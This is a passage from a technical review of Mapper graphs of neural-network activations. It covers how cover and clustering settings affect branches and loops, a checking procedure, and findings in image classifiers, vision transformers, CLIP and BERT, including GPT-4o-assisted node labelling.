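Rathore's clouds are much larger, but their points are spread very unevenly along the lens. The vector lengths follow a bell-shaped distribution with long tails, while the 70 intervals have equal width. For a normal distribution cut off at four standard deviations on either side, with 30% overlap, an interval in the middle would hold about 19,400 of the 300,000 vectors, and one at 3.5 standard deviations only about 40. Clusters in the real graphs also vary widely in size, from a handful of vectors to thousands. The team drew its examples of branches and loops from relatively small clusters, because the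 most common classes in a very large cluster are a poor summary of its contents.

As a remedy, Rathore and colleagues propose adjusting the intervals so that each holds about the same number of vectors. This would make the nodes comparable in size. It would also change how to read the graph, because the number of nodes in a branch would depend on how many vectors the branch contains rather than on the range of lengths it covers.

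### The elbow rule for the joining distance

Both image studies set DBSCAN's joining distance with a rule from the 1996 paper that introduced the algorithm. The analyst finds the distance from each point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is DBSCAN's minimum number of points (five in both studies), and plots these distances in increasing order. The curve rises slowly for points in dense regions, then sharply for isolated ones. The analyst uses the distance at this bend, called the elbow, as the joining distance. Most points then have enough close neighbours to form clusters, and DBSCAN treats most of the points beyond the bend as outliers.

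For InceptionV1, the elbow distance is 830 in layer 3a, the first of the nine layers studied, 1,750 in layer 4a, and 260 in layer 5b, the last. The alternative setting of 1,000 for all layers is therefore nearly four times the elbow distance in 5b but little more than half of it in 4a. With one fixed distance, graphs of different layers can differ merely because the scale changes, so the elbow distances are better for comparing layers.

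The rule can give too small a distance for Mapper, because it is based on neighbours in the whole cloud, while DBSCAN clusters each slab separately and some of those neighbours are in other slabs. On the clock face from the previous section, the two nearest neighbours of the 2 are the 1 and the 3, both 0.52 away. The middle slab does not include the 1, so there the second-nearest neighbour of the 2 is the 4, which is 1 away. More intervals make the slabs thinner and leave more neighbours out, so an analyst who raises the number of intervals should expect fragments even if the elbow distance was right for the whole cloud.

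When Purvine and colleagues added noise to their images, they kept the joining distances from the clean images so that the graphs would be comparable. The branches became less distinct as the noise increased, but this could be partly because those distances no longer suited the noisier point cloud.

### What the theorems guarantee

Carrière and Oudot worked out which features a given set of intervals erases when the whole continuous shape is known, not just a sample. Separate pieces always survive. A branch that points towards higher lens values disappears if it starts and ends within one interval and does not reach the overlap with the next interval up. A branch that points towards lower values disappears if it does not reach the overlap with the next interval down. A loop disappears if it fits within two neighbouring intervals.

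The position of the intervals can therefore decide whether a short branch is visible. Suppose the intervals have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, one of them runs from 0.7 to 1.7, and a branch splits off at a lens value of 0.8 and ends at 1.3. The next interval starts at 1.4, so the only interval that contains the tip of the branch also contains the split, and the graph does not show the branch. If all the intervals move down by 0.2, the next one starts at 1.2 and contains the tip as a separate cluster, so the branch appears. Software usually spaces the intervals evenly between the smallest and largest lens values, so one exceptionally long vector can shift all of them.

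According to a stability theorem for Mapper graphs, a feature is more fragile the closer it is to the size at which the intervals would erase it. Branches longer than one interval and loops longer than two survive wherever the intervals start.

Carrière and colleagues turned their convergence result into a recipe for choosing the settings from a finite sample:

1. Choose an overlap $g$ between one third and one half.
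2. Draw a subset of $N/(\log N)^{1+\beta}$ of the $N$ points, for some small positive $\beta$. For 300,000 vectors, that is roughly 23,000.
3. Find the distance from every point to the nearest member of the subset, and use the largest of these distances as the joining distance $\delta$.
4. Find the largest difference in lens value between any two points within $\delta$ of each other, and make the intervals very slightly longer than this difference divided by $g$.

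The recipe ties interval length to the joining distance. Two vectors a distance $\delta$ apart cannot differ in length by more than $\delta$, so when the lens is vector length, the recipe's intervals are at most about two to three times as long as the joining distance. The three studies of activations chose intervals and joining distances separately. None of their standard overlaps (20, 25, 30 and 50%) lies strictly between one third and one half, although a few of Rathore's figures use 40%.

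Its third step is also sensitive to outliers, because a single isolated vector can determine $\delta$ for the whole graph. In a cloud with long tails, $\delta$ may be large enough to merge groups that are clearly separate.

The guarantee behind the recipe assumes that the points are independent draws from a distribution on a smooth shape, and that no part of the shape is too rare. Formally, there must be constants $a$ and $b$ such that a ball of radius $t$ around any point of the shape has a probability of at least

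$$\min(1, a\,t^b)$$

Adam Brown, Omer Bobrowski, Elizabeth Munch and Bei Wang showed in 2020 that, under certain sampling conditions, two point clouds drawn from the same probability density concentrated on the underlying space have Mapper graphs that are close to each other.

Rathore, Wang and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on either result. Nobody can verify that activation vectors follow a distribution of the required kind, or that 300,000 of them are enough to approximate the underlying space. It is also doubtful that the space is smooth, because many image classifiers replace every negative activation with zero, which can fold the cloud along sharp creases. A shape with such a crease has a reach of zero, so no positive joining distance would meet the convergence theorem's limit of a quarter of the reach.

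The same paper warns that confirmation bias may lead users to adjust the settings until the graph shows what they hoped to find. Its authors believe that only automatic tuning could solve this, and they consider a practical way to do it an open question.

### Automatic settings and how well they work

The usual practice is to try many settings and keep those at which the graph hardly changes. Belchí and colleagues gave this practice a numerical basis in *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019), and they use their measure to find ranges of settings with reliable output. *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025), a study of banking data, defines the instability of a setting $\theta$ as

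$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(M_\theta(D), M_\theta(D')\big)\right]$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are two samples from the same source, $M_\theta$ is the Mapper graph at that setting, and $d$ is a distance between graphs. In that study the search produced a region of stable settings but no single best one, so the analyst still had to choose. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool for comparing explanations of a model's predictions, also selects its Mapper settings by stability.

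Stability alone is a poor criterion for choosing Mapper's settings, because a graph with one node is perfectly stable. Carrière and colleagues object that searching for stable settings gives no statistical guarantee. Sen and colleagues compared several variants of Mapper on stability, cluster quality and how well the graph preserves the shape of the data. These goals often conflicted, and no variant was best on all three.

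Other methods fit the cover to the data. One approach, from 2021, splits an interval in two when doing so improves an information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity. G-Mapper (2023) splits an interval when a statistical test shows that its lens values are not normally distributed. With either method, the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of intervals, but G-Mapper still needs a threshold for its test. The test result also depends on sample size, since with 300,000 vectors even a trivial departure from normality is significant. Differentiable Mapper (2024) adjusts the lens itself, using gradient descent to improve a score for the graph's topology. It could find a fork that standard lenses miss, but it also automates the search for an attractive graph, so its results need checking on data not used in the optimisation.

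*GK-Mapper* (2026) builds its cover by fuzzy clustering, in which a point can belong partly to several clusters. It proves a stability guarantee that covers only small changes, within a computable radius. The clustering method also estimates how the coordinates vary together within each cluster, which takes more than 131,000 numbers per cluster for 512-dimensional vectors. Many clusters in activation graphs contain only a few hundred vectors, too few for a reliable estimate.

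An experiment on other kinds of data gives some idea of how much the exact pattern of edges matters. In *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations*, Babus and Nasrin (2026) built Mapper graphs from motion-sensor recordings and molecular data at 30 combinations of intervals and overlap, and trained a classifier on the graphs. They repeated the test with the edges removed and with them perturbed. The table gives the best F1 score (from 0 to 1, averaged over classes) at any setting.

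| Data set | Original edges | Perturbed edges | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM (motion) | 0.832 | 0.826 | 0.796 |
| HAR (motion) | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.839 | 0.856 | 0.794 |
| PROTEINS (molecules) | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.717 |

The standard deviations are between about 0.04 and 0.11, so the original edges have no clear advantage over perturbed ones on any of the four data sets. Most of the useful information was in the node properties. Edges in activation graphs may still be meaningful, but a claim about a branch is a claim about edges, so it needs evidence beyond node purity.

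### A procedure for checking a branch

A particular finding still needs to be tested, even with an automatic method. The following checks use only standard software. The example is a fork in the graph with mostly horses on one branch and mostly deer on the other.

1. Write down the claim in a form that a program can test, before looking at more graphs. For example: "One node has two branches of at least three nodes each, one with at least 80% horses and the other with at least 80% deer."

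2. Build the graph over a grid of settings. Four numbers of intervals (35, 50, 70 and 100), three overlaps (20, 30 and 40%) and three joining distances (0.75, 1 and 1.33 times the elbow distance) make 36 graphs. Rathore's team needed 15 to 30 minutes per graph for 300,000 vectors on large servers, so the grid would take 9 to 18 hours per layer. Report the number of graphs that contain the fork. At one setting, also shift the starting point of the intervals, because a short branch can depend on it.

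3. Draw new vectors. For an image classifier, choose a different random position in each image, then repeat the analysis on two halves of the image set that have no images in common. Find the elbow distance again each time, since smaller samples have larger gaps.

4. Change the lens. Use about 20 random directions, because two can differ as much as Rair's did, and repeat the original length lens with cosine distance. If the fork appears with most lenses, it is unlikely to be a product of any one of them. If it appears only with length and straight-line distance, it may come from the spreading of rays described above. A fork that only one lens reveals can still be real, but the claim should then name the lens.

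5. Break up the cloud on purpose. Shuffle the values of each unit across the images, separately for every unit. Each unit keeps its own distribution, but the combinations of units that make up the shape are gone. If forks of the same size, labels aside, are as common in the shuffled cloud, the settings are producing them.

6. Shuffle the labels. Keep the graph, reassign the class labels at random among the images 999 times, and count how often the shuffled branches are at least as pure as the real ones. All vectors from one image must keep a common label. Small nodes make this check essential: 21% of the tweets on which Rair's annotators all agreed are offensive, so a node of two such tweets has a 67% chance of being pure even if the labels are random. An analyst who picked the best of the 36 graphs has to give each shuffled set of labels the same advantage, by taking its best result over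 all 36 as well.

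## Branches and loops in image classifiers

A node in a Mapper graph of activations is only a list of vectors, so the analyst has to work out what the images that produced them have in common. Rathore and colleagues built TopoAct for this purpose. They drew graphs for nine layers of InceptionV1, each from 300,000 photographs, and searched the graphs for branches and loops that a person could interpret.

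### What a node stands for

When a user selects a node, TopoAct lists its three most common classes with their shares and displays up to five photographs from each. It also displays synthetic pictures. A technique called feature visualisation makes these by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step, so that the network's activation vector $v$ for the picture comes to resemble a target vector $a$. The program maximises

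$$\frac{(a\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}} = (a\cdot v)\cos^{n}\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. With the dot product alone, a picture could score well by producing a very long $v$ that points only roughly the right way. The cosine factor makes that less worthwhile. The team synthesised one picture for each of the 300,000 vectors and one for the average vector of each node.

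These pictures do not show the length of $a$, which is the quantity that orders the graph. Doubling the length doubles the score of every candidate picture, so the highest-scoring picture stays the same. A row of pictures along a branch therefore shows only how the direction of the vectors changes.

Averages can also mislead. If a node holds some vectors for birds and some for dogs, the picture for their average will probably combine a beak with a snout, even if no single photograph produced anything in between. The individual pictures are a partial check on this. The photographs can mislead in a different way, because a face in one may lie outside the patch that its vector comes from.

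### Forks in InceptionV1

In layer 4c, a node of 381 vectors, about 0.13% of the cloud, leads to two branches. The node's most common classes are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. Along one branch, the top classes are horses and dog breeds, and the average pictures resemble an animal's leg. Along the other, the average pictures resemble distorted human faces. The class names on that branch don't suggest faces, but Rathore's team found people in the photographs for all the top classes, mostly in close-up. At the original node, the rugby and elephant photographs contain both legs and faces, and the wig photographs contain faces. The team concluded that the activation space divides here into leg features and face features.

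Class lists are weak evidence for a node this small. In a random draw of 381 vectors from 1,000 equally common classes, about seven classes would appear three or more times, so even a random node would have a top three to interpret. The shares that TopoAct displays next to the class names are more important than the names themselves.

The analysts chose the labels "leg" and "face" themselves. People appear in many ImageNet photographs of clothes, sports equipment and musical instruments, so it would be useful to know how much more often faces occur on this branch than among other vectors of similar length. A stricter test would be to mix cropped patches from both branches and ask people who have not seen the graph to sort them. The team reports neither the comparison nor the sorting test. A PCA plot of the fork's vectors does show the two branches pointing in different directions, which supports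 the split but not the labels.

A fork in layer 5a needs less interpretation because the class names distinguish birds from mammals. The node at the fork has 398 vectors, including some from images of oystercatchers and Brittany spaniels, and its average picture looks like a bird's left profile merged with a dog's right profile. One branch contains bee eaters, robins and lorikeets, and its pictures show an eye and a beak in varying colours. The other contains dogs, wolves and foxes, and its pictures show eyes and snouts.

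Another fork in layer 4c starts from 136 vectors and involves only vehicles, with minibuses, police vans, fire engines and limousines appearing throughout. The pictures show dark round wheels on one branch and tread-like patterns on the other. If this reading is right, the fork separates parts of vehicles rather than classes, so the labels the network learned to predict could not alone explain it.

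The team's boldest interpretation, which it calls speculative, is that the activation space may repeat itself. Two well-connected nodes in layer 5b each had square, round, pointed and bottle-shaped things as neighbours, but from almost entirely different classes. One node's neighbours included bath towels, bowls, hammers and beer bottles, while the other's included vests, mashed potato, ladles and whiskey jugs. However, ImageNet has hundreds of classes of household objects, so almost any handful of nodes will include something round and something square.

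### A loop of dogs and foxes

In layer 4d, six nodes dominated by dogs and foxes form a ring. Around the ring, the average pictures suggest body fur, then fur near the nose, then ears in two successive nodes. The fifth node is unclear and also contains Siamese cats and hogs. The sixth shows eyes and noses. Rathore and colleagues interpret the ring as representing different aspects of one kind of animal. Each photograph contributes only one vector, so the patches in the ring come from many different animals.

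The ring is also very small. Every edge connects nodes in neighbouring intervals of vector length, so a ring of six nodes can move at most three intervals before it has to return. It therefore spans at most four of the 70 intervals, which at 30% overlap is about 6% of the range of lengths. Within this band, some vectors of equal length fall into two separate clusters that join again at slightly shorter and slightly longer lengths.

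Such rings can easily arise by accident, as they did when Sen and colleagues cut their rolled-up sheet into thin slabs. The team does not say how many rings of this size the layer contains, or how many would remain after shuffling each unit's values across the images. Layer 5a has a similar ring of six bird nodes, one of which mixes partridges and ruffed grouse with leopards and jaguars. The team attributes this mix to texture. Without a count from shuffled data, these two loops are only leads to investigate. The evidence for the forks is somewhat better.

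### Ten classes in ResNet-18

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so an analyst can colour each node by its full mix of labels and rely less on interpreting pictures. Rathore's team did this for a ResNet-18 that classifies 93.24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the last layer, a node containing both horses and deer splits into a branch of horses and a branch of deer, and this fork is clearer than in any earlier layer. Frogs and cats also share a node before separating, possibly because they sit in similar postures.

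In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine and colleagues looked at all ten classes together, using 50,000 images. In the last convolutional layer (layer 16 in their numbering), the graph has a centre of short vectors from mixed classes. Branches of longer vectors extend from this centre, and each branch contains a single class. In their visual comparison of layers, the pattern weakens at layers 15, 13 and 12, and the graphs for layers 8 and 4 show little separation.

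The network was trained on all 50,000 of these images and their labels. Networks of this kind usually classify nearly all of their training images correctly, and their vectors for new images are often less clearly separated. The same graph for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would better show what the network does with images it wasn't trained on.

To build the clouds of foreground and background vectors, the team marked the foreground pixels with GrabCut, a standard segmentation program, and kept the best one or five positions per image. Foreground vectors had visible class branches at layers 15 and 16. Background vectors did too, so the team infers that background pixels probably help to separate the classes.

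That inference is plausible, since ships appear with water and aeroplanes with sky. But this deep in the network, a background vector can still carry information about the animal. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the region that can influence a vector in layer 15 or 16 is more than 90 pixels wide, while the images are 32 pixels wide, although the outer part of the region has much less influence than the middle. Painting out the animals and running the images again would distinguish the two explanations.

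To test robustness, Purvine and colleagues added random noise to every pixel. The graphs for layer 16 hardly changed at a standard deviation of 0.1, but the classes became harder to tell apart as the noise grew. At 0.3, the clouds with five foreground vectors per image still had good branches, while the branches were less distinct in the clouds with one foreground vector or with all positions. The researchers say this agrees with the intuition that noise lowers accuracy, but they do not compare the graphs with measured accuracies, so it is unclear whether the branches fade before or after the network starts making mistakes.

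Finally, they repeated the work on 13,000 larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes with four pretrained networks: ResNet-18, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and AlexNet. The networks differ considerably in design and range from 6.6 million to 61.1 million parameters. All four had class branches in the last layer with both random and foreground vectors, which is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one architecture. The result again applies to training images, since there are 1,300 images per class and ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class.

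### Measuring purity

Purvine and colleagues introduced three measures to put numbers on this. If node $i$ contains vectors from $c_i$ classes, its node purity is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{c_i}$$

The point purity $\beta_x$ of a vector $x$ is the average purity of the $n_x$ nodes that contain it, and the class purity $\gamma_k$ is the average point purity over the $N_k$ vectors of class $k$:

$$\beta_x = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i \ni x}\alpha_i \qquad\qquad \gamma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x \in k}\beta_x$$

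Node purity depends on the number of classes in a node but not on their proportions. A node with 99 deer and 1 horse has purity 1/2, the same as a node with 50 of each. Suppose node A holds those 99 deer and the horse, node B holds 10 deer, and 4 deer belong to both nodes.

| Vectors | Number | Point purity |
|---|---|---|
| Deer in A only | 95 | 1/2 |
| Deer in A and B | 4 | (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 |
| Deer in B only | 6 | 1 |
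| Horse in A | 1 | 1/2 |

The class purity for deer is then

$$\gamma_{\text{deer}} = \frac{95 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.75 + 6 \times 1}{105} \approx 0.54$$

Without the horse it would be 1, so one vector out of 106 almost halves the score.

In the ResNet-18 graphs, purity rises towards the deeper layers for every way of choosing positions, but no class reaches 0.6 in any layer. The single-class branches in the pictures evidently either do not contain most of the vectors or include some from other classes. A purity of 0.55 for deer could mean that half the deer vectors are in pure nodes and half are in nodes with all ten classes, or that nearly all of them are in nodes with one other class.

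The paper does not report how high purity would be if the labels were random, which depends heavily on node size. If each vector's label is drawn at random from ten equally common classes, the expected node purity is as follows.

| Vectors in the node | Expected purity with random labels |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

A graph that breaks into smaller nodes therefore gets a higher average node purity even if its classes are no better separated. Large nodes can score too low. One with 4,995 deer vectors and five vectors from four other classes is 99.9% deer but scores only 0.20, less than the average for five randomly labelled vectors. Some of the rise in purity with depth could come from a change in node sizes, and the published figures do not rule this out.

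Purity is even harder to interpret when a cloud includes several vectors from each image. Neighbouring positions in an image share most of their input and often have similar vectors, so five vectors from a single photograph of a deer can form a separate node with a purity of 1. Clouds with five foreground vectors per image had slightly higher purity than those with one random vector per image, but this may reflect either cleaner class information in the foreground or only this duplication.

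The shuffled-label check from the previous section would deal with both problems, because node size and duplication cannot explain the difference between the real score and the shuffled ones. Replacing $1/c_i$ with the share of the most common class would also make the score less sensitive to single stray points, although small nodes would still tend to score higher.

### Networks under attack

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a network to misclassify it. Adversarial training exposes the network to such images so that it learns to resist them. *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents Mapper graphs of the activations in networks trained this way. It reports that stronger attacks make the samples harder to tell apart in activation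 space and lower the network's accuracy. It also proposes using the graphs to find the images most vulnerable to attack.

Mixing of this kind is hard to avoid in the last layers, because the network computes its answer from their activation vectors and an attack can only change the answer by moving those vectors towards another class. The depth at which the mixing starts would be more informative, because it can't be inferred from accuracy. A successful attack might mix the classes from the first layers onwards or leave them separate until near the end.

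Adversarial training also tends to make a network less accurate on unaltered images. In *Topology-Preserving Adversarial Training*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) link this drop in accuracy to disruption of the way those images are arranged in activation space. They do not use Mapper, but their result suggests comparing Mapper graphs of the same unaltered images in a normally trained and an adversarially trained network.

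### Vision transformers and CLIP

The networks above are all convolutional. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, have since become a common alternative. Recent topological work on them uses persistent homology more than Mapper. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) studied ViT-B/16, a 12-layer transformer, using 200 CIFAR-10 test images, 20 from each class. They joined vectors that lay within a chosen distance of each other and compared the groups with the classes.

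Their results show why purity is not enough. They define purity as the share of images that belong to the majority class of their group, which avoids the problem of the single horse. Purity was above 0.95 in every layer, but in the early and middle layers this meant almost nothing, because the 200 images formed about 199 groups and a group with only one image is always pure.

The paper therefore also measures homogeneity, the share of images that lie in the largest group of their own class. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05, the lowest possible value, until the late layers, then rose to 0.77 in the second-to-last layer and 0.87 in the last, where the number of groups fell to about 33. As with ResNet-18, the class structure appears late, and here the network did not train on the images.

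The low figures for early layers partly reflect the choice of distance, which maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. If a layer has no class structure, leaving every image on its own scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, while putting all images into one group scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37. If the weights were swapped, the single group would score higher, and homogeneity would be 1. The high values in the last two layers are more convincing, because purity and homogeneity are both high there at the same distance.

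Athreya and Rosen also tested noise and, unlike Purvine's team, measured accuracy. Gaussian noise reduced accuracy from 96% to 91.5%, and the class groups merged at somewhat shorter distances than without noise. Turning 10% of the pixels black or white reduced accuracy to 62%, and most classes collapsed into a few large groups.

*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) follows a smaller vision transformer through 100 rounds of training. The paper computes its persistent topological measures by tracking one validation image across the layers, so they describe how the network processes that image and cannot show whether classes separate.

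*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) applies Mapper to CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It draws one graph for 5,000 images and another for their captions, using the distance between each image and its caption as the lens. Both graphs are long chains, but this similarity is not very informative, because each image has the same lens value as its caption and so falls into the same slabs.

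The image graph groups pictures of women with pictures of women beside fire hydrants, and separates pictures of hydrants alone. The caption graph instead groups captions that mention a hydrant, with or without a woman, and separates those about women alone. CLIP's training had no "woman with fire hydrant" class, so this grouping cannot simply restate its training labels. However, this is only one example, which the authors picked from 24 matched regions.

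In a trial of their software with five researchers, one participant assumed that nodes close together on the screen were similar clusters. People used to scatter maps may well make the same mistake. The findings also have little independent replication so far, because Bei Wang of the University of Utah co-authored this study, TopoAct, Purvine's paper and the work on adversarial training.

### What class branches add to accuracy

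Some of the pattern in the last layer follows from how a classifier computes its output. The formula for the ratio of two class probabilities, given in the previous section, limits how confident the network can be:

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{P_k} \le \lVert w_j - w_k\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert$$

where $a$ is the image's final activation vector and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the weight vectors of the two classes. A short vector cannot give a confident answer whatever its direction. If the weight vectors are 1 apart, a vector of length 2 allows odds of at most about 7 to 1, and one of length 8 allows almost 3,000 to 1. A network that is confident and usually right must therefore have long vectors that point in different directions for different classes, while short vectors belong to doubtful cases. With vector length as the lens, a mixed centre surrounded by purer regions is what one should expect. (For vectors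 from single positions, this holds only loosely.)

However, a classifier can be accurate without its Mapper graph having separate branches. If the points formed a flat disc divided into ten wedges, one per class, the final step could classify every point correctly. But the points in each range of lengths would form an unbroken ring in which neighbouring wedges touch, so Mapper would draw a chain of mixed nodes with no forks. The branches in the real graphs therefore indicate gaps between classes that are wider than the joining distance, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

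Even gaps are not very surprising for training images. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, in which the vectors of each class tend to move closer to their average when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Gaps on test images would be more informative, as would branches that join related classes before separating them. Horses and deer share a node in ResNet-18, but a table of the network's errors might also pair them. The Mapper studies do not test whether the graph predicts confusions that the table leaves out.

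Athreya and Rosen found some evidence that class structure can change more than accuracy does. They stored the transformer's weights as 8-bit integers, a common way to make a model smaller and faster. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in the second-to-last layer and from 0.85 to 0.80 in the last. In a ResNet-50, accuracy stayed at 89.5%, but they still detected changes in the groups. The samples are small, and it is unknown whether the changes cause trouble later, for example on unusual images.

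The forks in middle layers could tell us more than the class branches because they show splits that are not in the labels, such as legs from faces or wheels from treads, but these findings are also the least supported by measurement. For forks between classes, Rathore and colleagues suggest that if two classes separate at some layer but the network still confuses them, a developer could widen the layers after that point or add training images of those two classes. They did not retrain a network on this advice and compare it with one given the same extra capacity or images elsewhere, which would test whether the fork's position is useful.

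## Mapper graphs of words in language models

Mapper graphs of text are easier to interpret than those of images because an analyst can read the sentences behind a node, without needing synthetic pictures or having to guess which image patch a vector comes from. In the TopoAct paper, Rathore and colleagues also applied Mapper to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them.

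They ran 4,780 English sentences through the base version of BERT without training it further. The sentences contain 81,857 tokens, about 11,000 of them punctuation marks. Each of BERT's 12 layers gives a cloud of 81,857 points in 768 dimensions, one for each token.

### Two words, and two uses of one word

In layer 12, a chain of nodes contains both "me" and "my". Further along, "me" splits off into its own branch, and the chain continues with "my" alone. One sentence on the "my" side contains "me", in the phrase "on me bike", where "me" is dialect for "my". The team therefore argues that BERT distinguishes the two pronouns by meaning and not just by spelling.

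One sentence is weak evidence for this. The rest of the split is unsurprising, since "me" and "my" are different tokens and so enter the network with different vectors. BERT's training also suggests a simpler explanation for the bicycle example. The last layer's output is used to predict the word at each position, and "my" is more likely than "me" before "bike".

A split in layer 9 is more informative because the same word appears on both sides. A node of prepositions leads to two branches, one with "in" used for time ("in March") and the other with "in" used for place ("in Paris"). BERT starts from the same word vector in both cases, so the difference must come from the rest of the sentence. The split also resembles a classification of prepositions that linguists had worked out by hand. The team does not report how many uses of "in" end up on the wrong branch, which would be easy to count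 and would measure how well the branches separate the two meanings.

Layer 9 has other branches of this kind. It has separate nodes for water in the sea, in cooking and in the weather, and the cooking node is next to other kitchen liquids such as olive oil. "After" and "when" are also separate, perhaps because "when" can introduce an explanation as well as a time. The team also found clusters and links that looked noisy but stayed stable, so the readable branches are selected examples.

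### Early and late layers

In layer 3, a node of general adjectives splits into words for size, such as "bigger" and "highest", and words for quality, such as "best" and "better". These groups follow dictionary meaning, whereas the branches in layer 9 follow how a word is used in its sentence. Rathore's team notes that this matches earlier research, which found local grammar and context-free word meaning in BERT's lower layers and sentence-level structure in the higher ones.

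The graphs are weak support for this because the team clustered layer 3 by cosine distance and layer 9 by straight-line distance, which can produce different clusters unless all the vectors have the same length. A fairer comparison would use one distance for both layers and follow one word, for example by checking whether "in" already splits in layer 3.

### How fine-tuning rearranges the graph

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on labelled examples of one task. In *TopoBERT*, Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tracked this process in BERT-base (110 million parameters), the similar RoBERTa-base, and BERT-Tiny (4.4 million). In one kind of task, the model sorts prepositions by meaning, using either fine-grained "role" labels or broader "function" labels. In the other, it names the grammatical relation between two words, and each point is the two words' vectors joined end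 to end. The team saved the larger models after every five updates and BERT-Tiny after every 15, so that users could compare graphs during fine-tuning.

Their measure of purity takes the proportions of the labels into account. For a node $X$,

$$p(X) = 1 - \frac{H(D_X)}{H(D)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, $D_X$ is the mix of labels in the node and $D$ is a perfectly even mix. The node with 99 deer and one horse, which scores 1/2 on Purvine's measure, would score about 0.98 here with ten classes. Small nodes can still look better than they are. If the even mix covers 41 labels, a node of three tokens with three different labels scores 0.70.

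For BERT-base trained on the role labels, purity in the last layer rose sharply between updates 5 and 70, then only slightly by update 175, when training had converged. The team concludes that the overall structure settles before training ends, and suggests that developers monitor the graphs alongside the usual statistics. They also report that average purity correlates with performance on unseen text. This correlation makes purity a more credible measure, but it also means ordinary accuracy might have levelled off at the same point.

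After fine-tuning, the graphs for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base consist of separate chains that mostly hold a single label, while the graph for BERT-Tiny keeps several large chains of nodes with mixed labels. Some of this separation by label follows from the task, as it does in the last layers of image classifiers.

The team also found a pattern that the labels do not capture. In RoBERTa-base, a chain of tokens all labeled "Identity" runs from "as" at the front of a clause to "as" later in the sentence. They present this as a grammatical distinction that the model learned without being explicitly trained to. However, RoBERTa is case-sensitive, so "As" at the start of a sentence is a different token from "as" in the middle, and the model also receives each token's position. Either difference could produce the chain even if the model does not represent clauses. Rerunning the analysis on lower-case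 text would remove capitalization as a possible cause.

Mixed chains can help an analyst find out why a model confuses certain labels. One chain in layer 9 of BERT-base, partway through fine-tuning, combines "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme", and its sentences are all about money. In the grammar task, adjective–noun pairs and noun–noun pairs share a node before branching apart. An ordinary table of errors would list these pairs of labels but would not show that the confused sentences in the first example are all about money.

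### Labelling graphs with GPT-4o

Reading every node by hand is slow, because a Mapper graph of one BERT layer has about 360 nodes on average when built from 4,282 tokens from the preposition task. In *Explainable Mapper*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to propose and check descriptions. They call the system's two parts agents, but each is a set of fixed prompts and calculations that does no planning. The software also handles Ball Mapper graphs.

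The system describes five kinds of element.

| Element | What it is | What GPT-4o receives |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A cluster of tokens | The sentences, with the token in brackets |
| Edge | An overlap between two clusters | The shared sentences, and those in only one cluster |
| Path | The shortest chain between two chosen nodes | The sentences of each node, in order |
| Component | A connected piece of the graph | All its sentences |
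| Trajectory | A series of small edits that turns one sentence into another | The first and last sentence |

Loops are missing from the list because small ones in Mapper graphs can be artefacts.

GPT-4o describes each node in the role of a linguist. It considers features such as parts of speech, surrounding words, tone and meaning, then writes three keywords and a summary of at most 50 words. It can also compare two nodes, components, edges or paths. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that describing and checking a node takes 3 to 3.5 seconds, so a graph of 360 nodes would take about 20 minutes if the software processed the nodes one at a time.

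GPT-4o receives only sentences, not the activation vectors. When it summarizes a node, it receives only sentences from that node, so it has no basis for comparing how well a description fits the node with how well it fits the rest of the corpus. In one example, a node's description mentions "verbs in an economic context". The text comes from the CIA World Factbook, which covers the economies of many countries, so that phrase would fit many other nodes too.

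The prompt for paths introduces another bias. It includes the claim that word usage "evolves across clusters of sentences over time" and an instruction for GPT-4o to summarize the change. A path in a Mapper graph has no time or direction, and a capable language model can probably find a progression in almost any sequence of sentences. Giving GPT-4o the same nodes in shuffled order would show how much of the progression it describes comes from the prompt.

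### Checking a description by altering the text

The second agent tests whether a description survives small changes to the sentences. For a node, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes five variants of each sentence, either by rephrasing it or by replacing one word. It keeps the bracketed token and adds no negation.
2. The model under study, such as BERT, computes the token's vector in each variant.
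3. The software keeps a variant only if its average distance to the node's original vectors is below the average distance between pairs of those vectors.
4. GPT-4o describes the retained variants, using the same prompt as before.
5. A small language model called MiniLM turns the old and new descriptions into vectors. The cosine of the angle between them is the consistency score.

The rule in step 3 favours variants near the middle of a cluster. Suppose a node has ten vectors spaced one unit apart along a line. The average distance between pairs is 3.67. A variant identical to the vector at either end has an average distance of 4.5 to the ten vectors, so the software discards it. The same happens to variants identical to the vectors next to the ends. Since Mapper nodes can be long chains, the new description may leave out the parts of the node that differ most from the centre.

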